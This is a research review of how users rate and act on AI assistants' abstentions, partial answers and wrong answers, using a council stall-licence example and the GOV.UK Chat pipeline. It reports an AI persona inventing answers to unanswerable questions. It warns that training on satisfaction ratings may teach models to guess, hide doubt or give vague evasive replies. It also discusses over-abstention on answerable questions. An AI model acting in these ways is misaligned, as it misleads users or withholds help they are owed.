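Most of these tests have no label for a partial answer. Suppose a model replies to the stall question with "Register your food business at least 28 days before you start trading. I could not find how long councils take to decide on a stall licence." The table shows how each scoring scheme would probably treat this reply.

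| Test | Scoring scheme | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Majithia and colleagues | Six types of reply, reduced to answer or abstention | Answer if the second sentence counts as a disclaimer, abstention if it counts as a knowledge gap |
| *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* | Partial information without a committed answer is abstention | Abstention |
| Thakur and colleagues | Abstention, premise denial or attempt, with half marks for partly correct answers | Half marks as an attempt, none as an abstention, if the question is classed as answerable |
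| Itai and colleagues | Matches the reference answer or doesn't | A failure, unless the reference is also partial |
| *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* | The model must select "answer" or "abstain" | Depends on the model's own choice |

CitizenQuery-UK's scheme labels some replies oddly. A reply that answers the question and recommends an expert counts as an answer. One that gives general information when the user asked for something specific counts as an abstention, even if it expresses no uncertainty. "Approval usually takes a few weeks" could therefore count as an abstention, although a trader would read it as an answer. A reply that corrects a false premise without answering the question also counts as an abstention, so telling a trader that councils can't refuse a food registration might get the same label as "I don't know".

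Two-way labels can also make a harmful reply look safe. In the over-searching study, a reply to an unanswerable question is correct if it offers partial information without committing to an answer. If a user asks how long approval takes, the reply "You must register 28 days before you start trading" might therefore be marked correct. Adding "I could not find the processing time" wouldn't improve the score.

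A test of partial answers would have to score each part of a question separately. Mohammadi's test with three-part questions comes closer to this. For the stall question, a fuller test would give separate marks for stating the registration rule, saying what the documents don't cover, and suggesting where to find the rest.

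## Experiments on how users rate refusals and partial answers

In other experiments, unlike the model tests, researchers showed replies to people and asked how satisfied they were, how accurate each reply seemed, or whether they would use the system again. In the most direct comparison, people were more satisfied with a false answer than with no answer. This is some evidence against the view that no answer is better than a misleading one, although its strength depends heavily on what the participants knew when they gave their ratings.

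### False answers rated above no answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, gave 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with one reply per question. Many of the questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum, concerned common misconceptions. Some replies were correct two-sentence answers. Others were believable false answers, which a model wrote by changing important details of the correct ones. For example, the correct answer to whether American lawyers can lie for a client was no, and the false one was that they can sometimes bend the truth.

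The remaining replies were "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly the same words. The researchers call these refusals, but they are abstentions as this report uses the term, because the questions were harmless and, when the system gave a reason, it was missing or conflicting information.

Participants in one group saw no abstentions, those in two groups saw two each, and those in the other two groups saw four each. One group in each pair saw abstentions with a reason, either "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information". In every group, half of the actual answers were false. The table gives average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

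| Group | Correct answers | False answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Participants rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones, at about 3.1 versus 3.9 out of 5. They were still far more satisfied with a false answer than with an abstention.

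But 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, so the average participant was unsure about the false answers. Participants weren't told that some answers were false until all the ratings were in. The result therefore shows that people prefer an answer they half doubt to no answer, but not that they would choose an answer they knew to be false.

The wording of the rating question also put abstentions at a disadvantage, because participants had to say how satisfied they were with "the AI's answer", and an abstention doesn't contain one. Participants also hadn't chosen the questions put to the AI and had no stake in the answers. Someone with money at stake might be angrier about getting no answer, or more grateful not to get a wrong one.

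### Giving a reason

Adding a reason raised satisfaction with abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91 when two of the 18 replies were abstentions. When four were, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. The difference between these two effects was significant, so reasons seem to help less when a system abstains often. An assistant whose corpus has many gaps could easily abstain more often than four times in 18 (22%).

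The two reasons worked equally well. One of them, not finding enough relevant information, is close to the reason a document-limited assistant would have to give. Even so, the best-rated abstentions scored more than a point below the false answers.

The effect may also have been weaker in the groups with four abstentions because participants who got reasons saw each one twice, in the same words, and tired of the wording rather than the abstentions. An assistant that named the particular gap each time ("I could not find how long councils take to decide on a stall licence") would repeat itself less, but the experiment can't show whether this would keep satisfaction up.

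Earlier research also found that people dislike bare abstentions. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of turning down a request in two studies, one about a model's technical limits and one about its policies. Participants found a brief denial with no reason more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated a diverting style, which steers the user towards something else. Because one of the studies covered requests the model was unable to fulfil, this gives some support for including a pointer in an abstention.

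### Judging the whole system

Participants gave individual abstentions low ratings, but they didn't rate the systems that abstained significantly lower overall. After the 18 replies, Nahar and colleagues asked participants how competent, trustworthy and useful the system was, along with ten similar questions. The combined scores didn't differ significantly between the five groups. The system that never abstained scored 0.09 points higher on the five-point scale than the average of the others, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.28. Abstaining at these rates is therefore unlikely to lower a system's overall rating by much. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found systems that withheld uncertain predictions just as competent and trustworthy as systems that always made a prediction.

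Abstaining didn't improve the system's reputation either. Participants rated the answers it did give as no more accurate or confident than answers from the system that never abstained. The researchers conclude that users don't automatically take caution as a sign of good judgement.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks because the abstentions replaced equal numbers of correct and false answers, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group. The systems that abstained were no more accurate when they answered, and the participants were right not to trust them more. A good document-limited assistant abstains mainly when it would otherwise be wrong. People who used one for weeks might notice that its answers were usually right, but an experiment with 18 replies and random abstentions can't test this.

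Ratings also varied with participants' need for cognitive closure, the psychological term for a preference for definite answers and a dislike of uncertainty. Participants rated how well six statements described them, including "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Those who scored one standard deviation above the average rated the system that never abstained 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. Among people with average or low scores, the difference wasn't significant.

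Relative to actual answers, people with a high need for closure rated individual abstentions no lower than other participants did. But they were slightly worse at telling correct answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need for closure. If a publisher tried to please these users by stopping its assistant from abstaining, it would give them more false answers, which they are slightly less likely than others to notice.

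Participants were also more favourable to abstention when asked about it in general than when rating it. On average, they rated their agreement at 4.1 out of 5 with the statement that it is more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk giving false information, but at only 3.0 with "I would rather get some answer from AI systems than no answer at all." People can sincerely support caution as a policy and still be annoyed when they get no answer themselves. A survey about principles would therefore make abstention look more popular than ratings of individual replies do.

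### Partial replies that hide what they leave out

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested something that sounds similar to partial answers, which Nahar and colleagues didn't test. Its 480 participants, also in the United States, rated eight replies each, for 3,840 ratings. The requests could be innocent or harmful depending on the reason for them. For example, a participant might ask how companies prevent network intrusions while playing either an IT specialist or a hacker.

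There were five types of reply. Full compliance answered the request. A flat refusal said only "I can't answer that" or similar. An explained refusal added a reason, and a redirection offered help with a related, safer topic. Partial compliance gave general information without any details the user could act on. The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales, calculated from the published results. Higher scores are better for satisfaction and transparency but worse for frustration.

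| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Compared with full compliance, partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points and a flat refusal lowered it by 3.45. Partial compliance also had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on helpfulness, transparency, ethical appropriateness and willingness to use the chatbot again. The pattern was similar whatever the participant's supposed motive. The published coefficients imply that for participants with an innocent motive, who are probably more like the users of a government website, partial compliance lowered satisfaction by about 1.6 points and a flat refusal by about 3.9.

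This is not good evidence for partial answers from a document-limited assistant, because Zheng and colleagues were studying safety refusals, not gaps in a set of documents. Their partial replies were also deliberately vague. The instructions for writing them required a reply that "appears cooperative" and prohibited any statement that it was leaving something out.

In the market-stall example, such a reply might be "Approval times depend on several factors, including the type of stall and the council's procedures." It sounds like an answer, but it includes neither a processing time nor a notice that one is missing.

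Participants rated replies that concealed a refusal about as transparent as replies that openly refused and gave a reason (4.41 and 4.25). They noticed that partial compliance answered less of the request than full compliance, rating it 1.34 points lower out of 7. But they apparently didn't see this as a lack of openness, presumably because the reply didn't indicate that the chatbot was holding anything back.

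An honest partial answer could therefore get a higher or a lower rating than partial compliance. Its extra useful content should help, but it also draws attention to what the user didn't get. The redirection result is just as hard to apply here. Redirection satisfied people no more than an explained refusal did, but it led them away from what they had asked for, while a pointer to the council's street trading page leads them towards it.

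### Replies that disclose their limits

Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, came closer to testing an honest partial answer. They showed 160 people three-sentence answers to ten questions. Some answers were good, while others contained errors, favoured one point of view or covered only one aspect of a complex subject. Most participants also saw the source passage and the system's confidence, along with a note on each flawed answer about a possible limitation, such as the subject being controversial. In half of the groups that saw these additions, the researchers deliberately made them inaccurate or irrelevant.

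Participants rated both good and flawed answers as most useful when they came without additions. Answers with accurate additions were rated higher than those with inaccurate ones. Whether the confidence and limitations appeared as text or graphics made little difference.

The researchers suggest two reasons. The additions took time to read, and they may have made people more critical. If they did make people more critical, a lower rating for a flawed answer could mean that the warning worked. A trader who learns that a reply doesn't cover processing times should find it less useful than a trader who wrongly thinks it does. But the experiment measured how useful people found the answers, not what they believed after reading them, so it can't show whether a warning was helpful or just annoying.

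The result is also weak evidence about how users rate answers that say what information is missing. Participants who saw the source also saw the confidence score, so it is unclear how much a limitation note alone would lower the rating. Only 32 people saw flawed answers with accurate notes. A note that a subject is complex is closer to "This information may be incomplete" than to "I could not find how long councils take to decide on a licence." The study also excluded cases in which the system finds no answer.

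Participants' comments were more favourable than their ratings. Eighteen people wrote that the notes on confidence and limitations helped them understand what the system couldn't do. But in the groups where the source didn't support the answer, nobody commented on the mismatch, so a link alone seems to give users little protection against unsupported answers.

*Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, tested whether people notice problems without a warning. It used ten questions that were only partly covered by the passages a search had found. One, similar to the market-stall question, was about the licences and permits a food truck needs. The 96 participants saw correct or false answers, with or without a source, and the sources for the false answers didn't support them. Neither the errors nor the missing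 sources significantly affected participants' satisfaction or their confidence in the answer, although the researchers had meant the errors to be easy to spot.

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people were clearly less satisfied with false answers. The topics may explain this, since many people have some idea of what happens to swallowed gum, but few know which permits a food truck needs. People usually consult official guidance because they don't know the rules, so they may be worse at detecting a false processing time than the results for gum and lawyers suggest.

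In a second part of the food-truck study, 27 people rated answers to broad or disputed questions, such as how the Watergate scandal affected President Nixon's legacy. They noticed when an answer gave only one point of view and were less satisfied with it. The sample was small, though, and one-sidedness is fairly easy to notice when the controversy is famous. It is much harder to notice that a reply has left out a stall licence, because a reply that mentions only food registration looks complete to a reader who doesn't already know about the licence.

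### The missing experiment

The table compares an honest partial answer with the replies that people have rated.

| Reply | Part of the answer | Statement of what is missing | Pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained abstention (Nahar and colleagues) | None | A general reason | None |
| Partial compliance (Zheng and colleagues) | Vague generalities | None | None |
| Redirection (Zheng and colleagues) | None | A refusal to give specifics | A different, safer topic |
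| Flawed answer with an accurate note (Łajewska and colleagues) | A full-looking answer with errors or omissions | A type of limitation | The source passage |
| Honest partial answer | The supported part | The particular gap | A place likely to have the rest |

None of these experiments tested the last row, and none limited the system to a fixed corpus. Nahar and colleagues suggest that future studies examine other replies, including partial answers, redirections and clarifying questions. Mohammadi, whose test used questions that the material only partly covered, argues that the worst reply for a reader gets the covered parts right but adds an unsupported claim without saying so, because the reader can't tell which sentence came from the source. This is plausible, but the test scored models and did not involve readers.

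Whether a partial answer is better than an abstention depends largely on *m*, the share of readers who take it as complete. None of these studies measured *m*, and satisfaction ratings wouldn't be enough to measure it. A test could show people different replies to the market-stall question and ask them how long approval takes. If 30% of those who read the partial answer said 28 days, *m* would be 0.3 for that wording. The researchers could then move the statement of what's missing to the first sentence, or add a pointer, and see whether *m* fell.

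### Training on ratings

User ratings can also influence how models behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to score well with the reward model. Nahar and colleagues warn that this could teach a model to guess. They imagine a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 and gets either the false answer "State College" or a reply that the model isn't confident enough to answer. The user may suspect that the first is wrong and still prefer it because it is concrete.

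Their satisfaction scores show how strong this incentive could be. In the group with two explained abstentions, a correct answer scored 3.77, a false one 2.99 and an abstention 1.91. If a developer used these scores as the values in Chow's rule, the assistant would never abstain, because even an answer certain to be false scores higher than an abstention.

Better abstention would lower an assistant's average satisfaction score. Suppose an assistant gives nine correct answers and nine false ones, for an average score of 3.38. A developer then changes it to abstain, and give a reason, on two of the questions it would have got wrong. It still gives nine correct answers, but its average score falls to 3.26. A publisher that compared the two versions by user ratings alone would choose the original, which gives more false answers.

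A confident tone may also raise ratings. In the same experiment, people tended to be more satisfied with replies that seemed more confident, with an average correlation of 0.56, or 0.51 for false answers alone. These correlations don't prove that sounding confident causes satisfaction, but a model trained to satisfy people could easily learn to leave out expressions of doubt.

Reward models, however, don't always rank replies as users did in these experiments. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models, plus GPT-4o as a judge, on the same five types of reply. The models often ranked partial compliance as the worst way to refuse, although users liked it best. Several ranked a flat refusal first when the request had a harmful purpose, while two ranked full compliance with openly harmful requests first, whatever the purpose. The nine language models they tested also seldom used partial compliance.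 These results concern safety, so they don't show how a reward model would score "I could not find that in the guidance", but they suggest that a developer should test this rather than assume that the scores match users' preferences.

Zheng and colleagues think training should favour partial compliance more. That may make sense when an assistant must avoid giving dangerous details without offending an innocent user. It could be harmful for a document-limited assistant, because a model rewarded for vague replies might learn to give them when it should state what the documents lack. A developer could prevent this by first checking that each claim has support and that the reply states what is missing, then using user satisfaction only to choose between replies that pass. Nahar and colleagues likewise recommend measuring the correctness of answers, the appropriateness of refusals and users' opinions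 separately.

### Why satisfaction is not benefit

All of these ratings came before anyone had relied on a reply. A trader who reads "Approval takes 28 days" may be delighted, book a pitch for the following month and lose the fee when the licence takes three months. Another may be irritated by "I could not find how long councils take", phone the council and book the right date. If both traders rated the replies straight after reading them, the false answer would score higher.

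In an experiment in *Know What Not To Know* (2023), 108 people labelled sentences about jackets and laptops with a computer suggesting labels. They were less accurate when the computer gave wrong suggestions than when it abstained. Satisfaction scores would not show this drop in accuracy unless people knew they had made a mistake.

Dissatisfaction can also do harm, because someone who gives up on a careful assistant may turn to a general chatbot that answers everything. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a flat refusal lowered people's willingness to use the chatbot again by about 3 points on a 7-point scale, compared with 1.2 for partial compliance. Nahar and colleagues included a similar question in their overall score, which didn't fall significantly when the system abstained. Timing may explain some of this difference, since Zheng and colleagues asked straight after each reply and Nahar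 and colleagues asked after all 18. A refusal may briefly make people want to leave without changing their view of a system that answers most of their questions. However, both experiments asked about intentions, and neither tracked whether people came back.

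## Experiments on what people decide after a wrong answer or none

Other experiments measure whether people reach the right answer or choice after reading a reply. Hardly any include an abstention. Most instead have a control group that answers the same questions without help, which is the nearest stand-in for an assistant that declines to answer.

A control group that never used the assistant is an imperfect match for people who asked it a question and got no answer. The control group hasn't lost time or become annoyed. It also can't infer anything from an abstention, whereas a trader who sees "I can't answer that from the guidance I have" might conclude that no rule exists, or that the question is complicated enough to need a phone call. A control group answers every question in the test, but a good document-limited assistant abstains only where its documents fall short, and those questions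 may be harder to answer from any source. An abstention can also include a pointer to a better source.

Control groups also differ in what their members can consult. Those who must rely on what they already know resemble users who give up after an abstention, while those who can search the web resemble users who keep looking.

### Medical decisions with good, bad or no search results

Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, included a control group of the first kind. They asked 60 university students whether ten medical treatments work, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. The students could answer "helps", "does not help" or "inconclusive". Reviews of clinical trials had found that five of the treatments help and five don't, so "inconclusive" was always wrong.

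For eight of the treatments, each student saw a page of ten search results, with either eight correct and two incorrect or the other way round. They could open the results but couldn't search again. For the other two treatments, the student decided without seeing any results. The table shows the decisions, with percentages calculated from the published results.

| Search results | Correct | "Inconclusive" | Opposite of the truth |
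|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | 65% | 26% | 10% |
| None | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| Mostly incorrect | 23% | 39% | 38% |

Students answered correctly less often with mostly incorrect results than with none, and less often than the 33% expected from random guessing. The share of "inconclusive" decisions hardly changed, so the incorrect results seem to have reversed correct beliefs without making students less sure. For example, half of the students with no results correctly said that cinnamon doesn't help diabetes, but none of the 24 who saw mostly incorrect results did.

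Every page of results included at least two correct ones, and one of these was always in the top three. Access to a correct source therefore did little to protect people from the incorrect ones around it. After seeing mostly incorrect results, students who knew a treatment well made correct decisions 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest, but they still did no better than students who saw no results.

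Declining to answer isn't always safer, though, because it leaves any false belief the user already has uncorrected. Only 8% of the students with no results knew that caffeine helps asthma, compared with 25% of those with mostly incorrect results, perhaps because some of them found the two correct ones. Only 12 students answered that question without results, so the difference may be due to chance.

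The experiment allows a comparison between misleading information and no information, but it showed people a page of ten results that disagreed, rather than one fluent reply from a chatbot. A single wrong answer could be more persuasive because the reader sees no disagreement.

### When people can search for themselves

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 online workers in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. Everyone could use the web. Three groups also saw chatbot-style answers attributed to a fictional "AI system A". The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose questions so that exactly half of the answers were wrong. The fourth group didn't know about the AI system and had to find the answers on its own.

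In two of the groups that had AI, half of the answers, chosen at random whether correct or wrong, began with an expression of doubt. The doubt was in the first person for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and impersonal for the other, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The table gives the researchers' estimates for each group.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answer | Did own web search |
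|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

People without the AI were right about 10 percentage points more often than people who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. They also spent less time on each question, 1.57 minutes compared with 2.13. Yet the two groups were about equally confident in their final answers, so the people with AI help didn't realise they were doing worse.

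The overall result comes from a test in which the AI was wrong on half the questions. Few publishers would release such an assistant, so the separate results for correct and wrong answers are more useful. On the four questions that the AI got right, 88.5% of people who saw its answers were correct, compared with 77.9% of those who didn't. On the four it got wrong, the figures were 33.0% and 64.7%. Wrong answers therefore lowered people's accuracy about three times as much as correct answers raised it.

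One reason is that an answer discourages people from looking further. Most of those who saw the AI's answers did no search of their own, and a wrong answer gives no obvious sign that a search is needed. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which asked people to imagine they were the patient receiving a medical reply, is consistent with this. They were about as inclined to follow low-accuracy AI advice as high-accuracy AI advice or a doctor's, and no more inclined to seek further information after it. But these were statements about an imagined situation, and the study compared replies only with each other, so it can't show whether any of them was better than no reply.

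### How accurate an assistant has to be

The first two experiments allow a rough estimate of when answering is better than silence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a correct answer that expressed no doubt raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points and a wrong one lowered it by 31.7, so *c* in Chow's rule is about 3 and the threshold for answering is a 0.75 probability of being correct.

The table uses the same calculation for both experiments. In the experiment by Pogacar and colleagues, "correct help" means a page of mostly correct results. The second row counts decisions that were the opposite of the truth, so lower is better.

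| Outcome | No help | Correct help | Wrong help | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision (Pogacar and colleagues) | 43% | 65% | 23% | 48% |
| Opposite decision (Pogacar and colleagues) | 20% | 10% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct answer (Kim and colleagues) | 78% or 65%, depending on the questions | 89% | 33% | 75% |

For correct decisions and answers, the thresholds are close to people's accuracy without help (43% in one experiment and 74% in the other), as the earlier formula for the value of silence predicts. An assistant for people who can search the web well therefore has to be much more accurate than one for people who have nowhere else to look.

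The figures also suggest that people could barely tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. Compared with working without the AI, its correct answers reduced people's mistakes by about 48%, and its wrong answers reduced their correct answers by about 49%. If people had been good at spotting errors, the second figure would have been much lower, and a less accurate assistant would still have been useful.

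These thresholds are rough. Kim and colleagues used only four questions of each kind, and the comparison between them was exploratory. People might also check less if an assistant were usually right, which would make its remaining errors more harmful. In the first and third rows, every mistake counts equally. If only opposite decisions count as failures, the threshold in Pogacar and colleagues' experiment rises from 48% to 63%, because "inconclusive" is no longer a failure for the students who had no help.

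### Whether "I'm not sure, but" helps

Doubt expressed in the first person significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant. The phrases appeared on correct and wrong answers at random, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers to believe. They probably helped by making people check. In the first-person group, people reported using their own web search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt, compared with 23% of the others.

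In that group, 52.0% of people were right when the AI gave a wrong answer but expressed doubt, compared with 43.6% when it expressed none. When the AI was correct, expressing doubt lowered their accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.2%. People who saw no AI answer did better than those who saw a wrong one, with or without doubt, and were right on 64.7% of the questions that the AI got wrong.

That matters when a document-limited assistant can't find how long approval of a stall licence takes. "I'm not sure, but it seems to be 28 days" would probably mislead fewer traders than "Approval takes 28 days", but some would still plan around the figure. Kim and colleagues didn't test "I could not find the processing time", which expresses doubt without suggesting an answer.

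Small changes in an answer's wording can have large effects on whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured reliance on answers with different openings. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I would answer it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". People therefore relied less on "I'm pretty sure it's" than on "I would answer it's", which gives no level of confidence.

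The 4% doesn't necessarily conflict with Kim and colleagues' results, in which 73.4% of final answers matched the AI's even when it expressed first-person doubt. The 73.4% includes people who reached the same answer through their own research, and 58.4% of answers matched even in the group that never saw the AI. Neither the 4% nor the 73.4% directly measures how many people a doubtful answer would mislead.

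People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system in future, with an average of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for the group that saw no doubt. Microsoft recommends first-person doubt in its guidance for designers, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users. An assistant that attached "I'm not sure" to every reply would probably lose much of the benefit of expressing doubt, because people couldn't check everything and might learn to ignore the phrase.

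### An assistant that sometimes admitted it had no data

One experiment, reported in *You Always Get an Answer* (Kaate, Salminen and colleagues, 2025), did include real abstentions. It used two AI personas, fictional characters that each represent a group of customers. The personas, Linda and Mark, were built from a survey of about 10,000 Americans' attitudes to AI. The chatbot behind them used RAG to answer from the survey, so it was fairly close to a document-limited assistant. Nahar and colleagues cite the experiment for the finding that an AI persona invented answers to unanswerable questions in 52% of cases.

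The 54 participants, mostly researchers and engineers, imagined that they worked for an AI company and had to find out seven things about its customers. The survey didn't cover one of them, how the persona felt about using generative AI to write social media posts. Participants could record that the persona was in favour, was opposed, was not sure or had refused to answer, or they could choose "No answer", which was correct.

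The chatbot gave 28 participants a plausible but unfounded answer, and 16 of them (57%) then chose a wrong option. Of the other 26, only one did. But these totals combine two kinds of bad reply. Some suggested an answer without mentioning the gap in the data, while others admitted the gap and suggested an answer anyway. The published counts make it possible to separate them:

| Chatbot's reply | Participants | Wrong option chosen |
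|---|---|---|
| Admits the gap, suggests no answer | 25 | 1 (4%) |
| Admits the gap, but also suggests an answer | 14 | 5 (36%) |
| Suggests an answer, doesn't mention the gap | 14 | 11 (79%) |

One more participant got a reply that did neither, and chose correctly.

Almost everyone understood a plain abstention, but abstentions that included related material were much less clear. One reply in the middle group said that the survey did not clearly show views on generative AI in social media writing, then reported that 43% of the persona's group had little confidence in how social media companies would use software to identify false information. This is much like telling a trader that the processing time is missing and then mentioning 28 days.

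The middle row is therefore the nearest available estimate of *m*, the share of readers who take a partial answer as complete. In the earlier worked example, a partial answer became worse than abstention when *m* passed about 0.16. Here *m* is 0.36, but with 14 people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 65%. The extra material in these replies also answered no part of the question, so they weren't good partial answers. The result is better evidence against adding loosely related facts to an abstention than against giving the half of an answer that the documents support.

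Participants noticed the padding too. One complained that the chatbot knew only a sentence and a half, adding, "The rest was not needed."

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers didn't assign the replies at random, so participants who got invented answers may have worded their questions differently. Some wrong choices may also have been less serious errors than they appear. One participant remarked that the persona had no specific information, "so I'm not sure", and may have chosen "Not sure" for that reason instead of "No answer". And because the task was to report what the survey contained, an abstention gave participants the correct option. In other settings, an abstention can leave the user's question unanswered. For example, a trader who learns that the guidance has no processing time still doesn't know how long to wait.

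The study therefore supports comparing an invented answer with an honest abstention only on whether people realise that the information is missing. Experience with chatbots had no detectable effect on who chose correctly, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

### Caseworkers with and without a chatbot

The strongest evidence for answering comes from a randomised trial with caseworkers who help people apply for public benefits. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how a chatbot's accuracy affects caseworkers' accuracy on questions about SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right. The chatbot's accuracy varied from 53% to 100%.

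Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. If that is a relative increase from 49%, accuracy would have risen to about 69%. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, add that newer staff benefited most. Their report comes from Nava, which developed the chatbot, though university researchers also took part in the evaluation.

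This is consistent with the medical experiments. Even the least accurate version of the chatbot was slightly more often right than caseworkers working without it, so the threshold rule predicts a benefit on average. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the AI was right 50% of the time and people without it 74%. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) includes a similar qualification when it summarizes the caseworker evaluation, saying that such chatbots help with factual questions when they are accurate.

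The gains in difficult cases are an argument against over-abstention, because a correct answer helps people most where they do badly on their own. A cautious assistant may decline complicated questions, such as how two benefits interact, even when its documents cover the point and the user has little chance of working it out alone. The decision to abstain should depend on whether the documents answer the question, not on how difficult it is for people.

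The trial can't show whether a wrong answer is better than none on a particular question, because an average gain can include many cases in which the chatbot misled someone. Caseworkers are also trained in benefit rules and may notice errors that an applicant would miss. Use of the chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, so a gain in a trial may not last unless an organisation keeps supporting its staff.

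### What people do when they get no answer

Kim and colleagues' unaided group did well because its members nearly always searched the web. They were experienced online workers who had to submit an answer, so they had a reason to keep going that an ordinary user may lack. In the persona experiment, 48 of the 54 participants asked the unanswerable question only once. The other six asked again, and two of them still chose a wrong option, although the chatbot kept replying that it had no data. Some participants rephrased the question and others gave up. Nahar and colleagues leave the effect of abstentions on later behaviour to future research. None of these experiments followed people who had a real problem to solve.

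Searching elsewhere after getting no answer isn't always safe. Earlier research that Pogacar and colleagues cite found that about 81% of a major search engine's top ten results for medical treatments reported that the treatment helps, while only 7% reported that it doesn't. Someone who got no answer about a useless treatment could easily see mostly incorrect results, like those in the experiment, where only 23% of the decisions people made after seeing them were correct. In that case, abstaining would have helped no more than a misleading answer.

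Pogacar and colleagues open with a real case of a bad second source. Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old Chinese student with a rare cancer, found a hospital on the search engine Baidu, apparently through an advertisement, after conventional treatment had failed. His family reportedly spent 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) there on an experimental treatment that didn't help. He later learned that there was no scientific evidence for it, and he died in 2016. Users who look elsewhere after a disappointing answer may likewise find sources that have something to sell.

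When an assistant abstains on a question about official rules, users might turn to a council's website, which is probably better than a guess. But if they turn to a general chatbot that guesses, they could still get a wrong answer, and the assistant's publisher can't see that error.

Giving up can be harmful too. Pogacar and colleagues didn't count "inconclusive" as a harmful decision because they assumed the person would look for more information before acting. That is reasonable for someone considering a treatment for jet lag. But a trader who gives up on working out the rules might open the stall without a required licence, or abandon a plan that would have been legal. The experiments give no figure for how many people would do either.

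A pointer could reduce both risks, but only if people follow it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants clicked a link in about a third of the AI's replies. Those replies already seemed to answer the question, so people might click more often after an abstention, when the link is all they have. In a follow-up to the search-results experiment, Abualsaud and Smucker (2019) found signs that the last document a person opens influences the final decision more than earlier ones do. If that also holds after an abstention, a trader who reads the council's page last is more likely to get the right date than one who then reads a forum post.

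## What the GOV.UK Chat pilots recorded

Users of a live assistant bring their own questions and may act on the replies, unlike the people in most of these experiments. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots with more than 10,000 users. The pilots measured accuracy, answer rate and satisfaction, but recorded much less about what people believed or did after getting a partial answer or no answer.

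### How the system works

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but GOV.UK Chat searches only about 100,000 of them. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* system record of October 2025, a filter removes document types that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot. Publicity for the 2026 launch gives a figure of 80,000 pages. The search index updates whenever a department publishes or changes a page, so an out-of-date answer probably comes from an out-of-date page rather than an old copy in the index.

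The corpus has gaps that users might not expect. The chatbot doesn't use other government websites, such as the Office for National Statistics site, or departments' online services, such as Universal Credit, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice. According to *Government’s AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, tax answers draw on guidance from HMRC, the tax authority, but not on its more detailed manuals. Those manuals are also on GOV.UK, so the website may cover a point that the chatbot can't find.

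A question goes through these steps:

1. Filters reject it if it contains a phone number, email address or card number, or looks like an attempt to trick the system.
2. A language model acts as a router and picks a way to respond. For example, it separates greetings and requests for advice from questions that GOV.UK content can answer.
3. The software searches for passages with a similar meaning, then moves more current and relevant types of document up the list.
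4. One of Anthropic's Claude models writes an answer from those passages.
5. Another call to a model checks the draft against a set of rules.
6. If the draft passes, the user sees it with links to the pages it came from.

At the fourth step, the Government Digital Service gives the model each passage with the headings above it. This should keep the 28-day rule for food businesses with the heading that names England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

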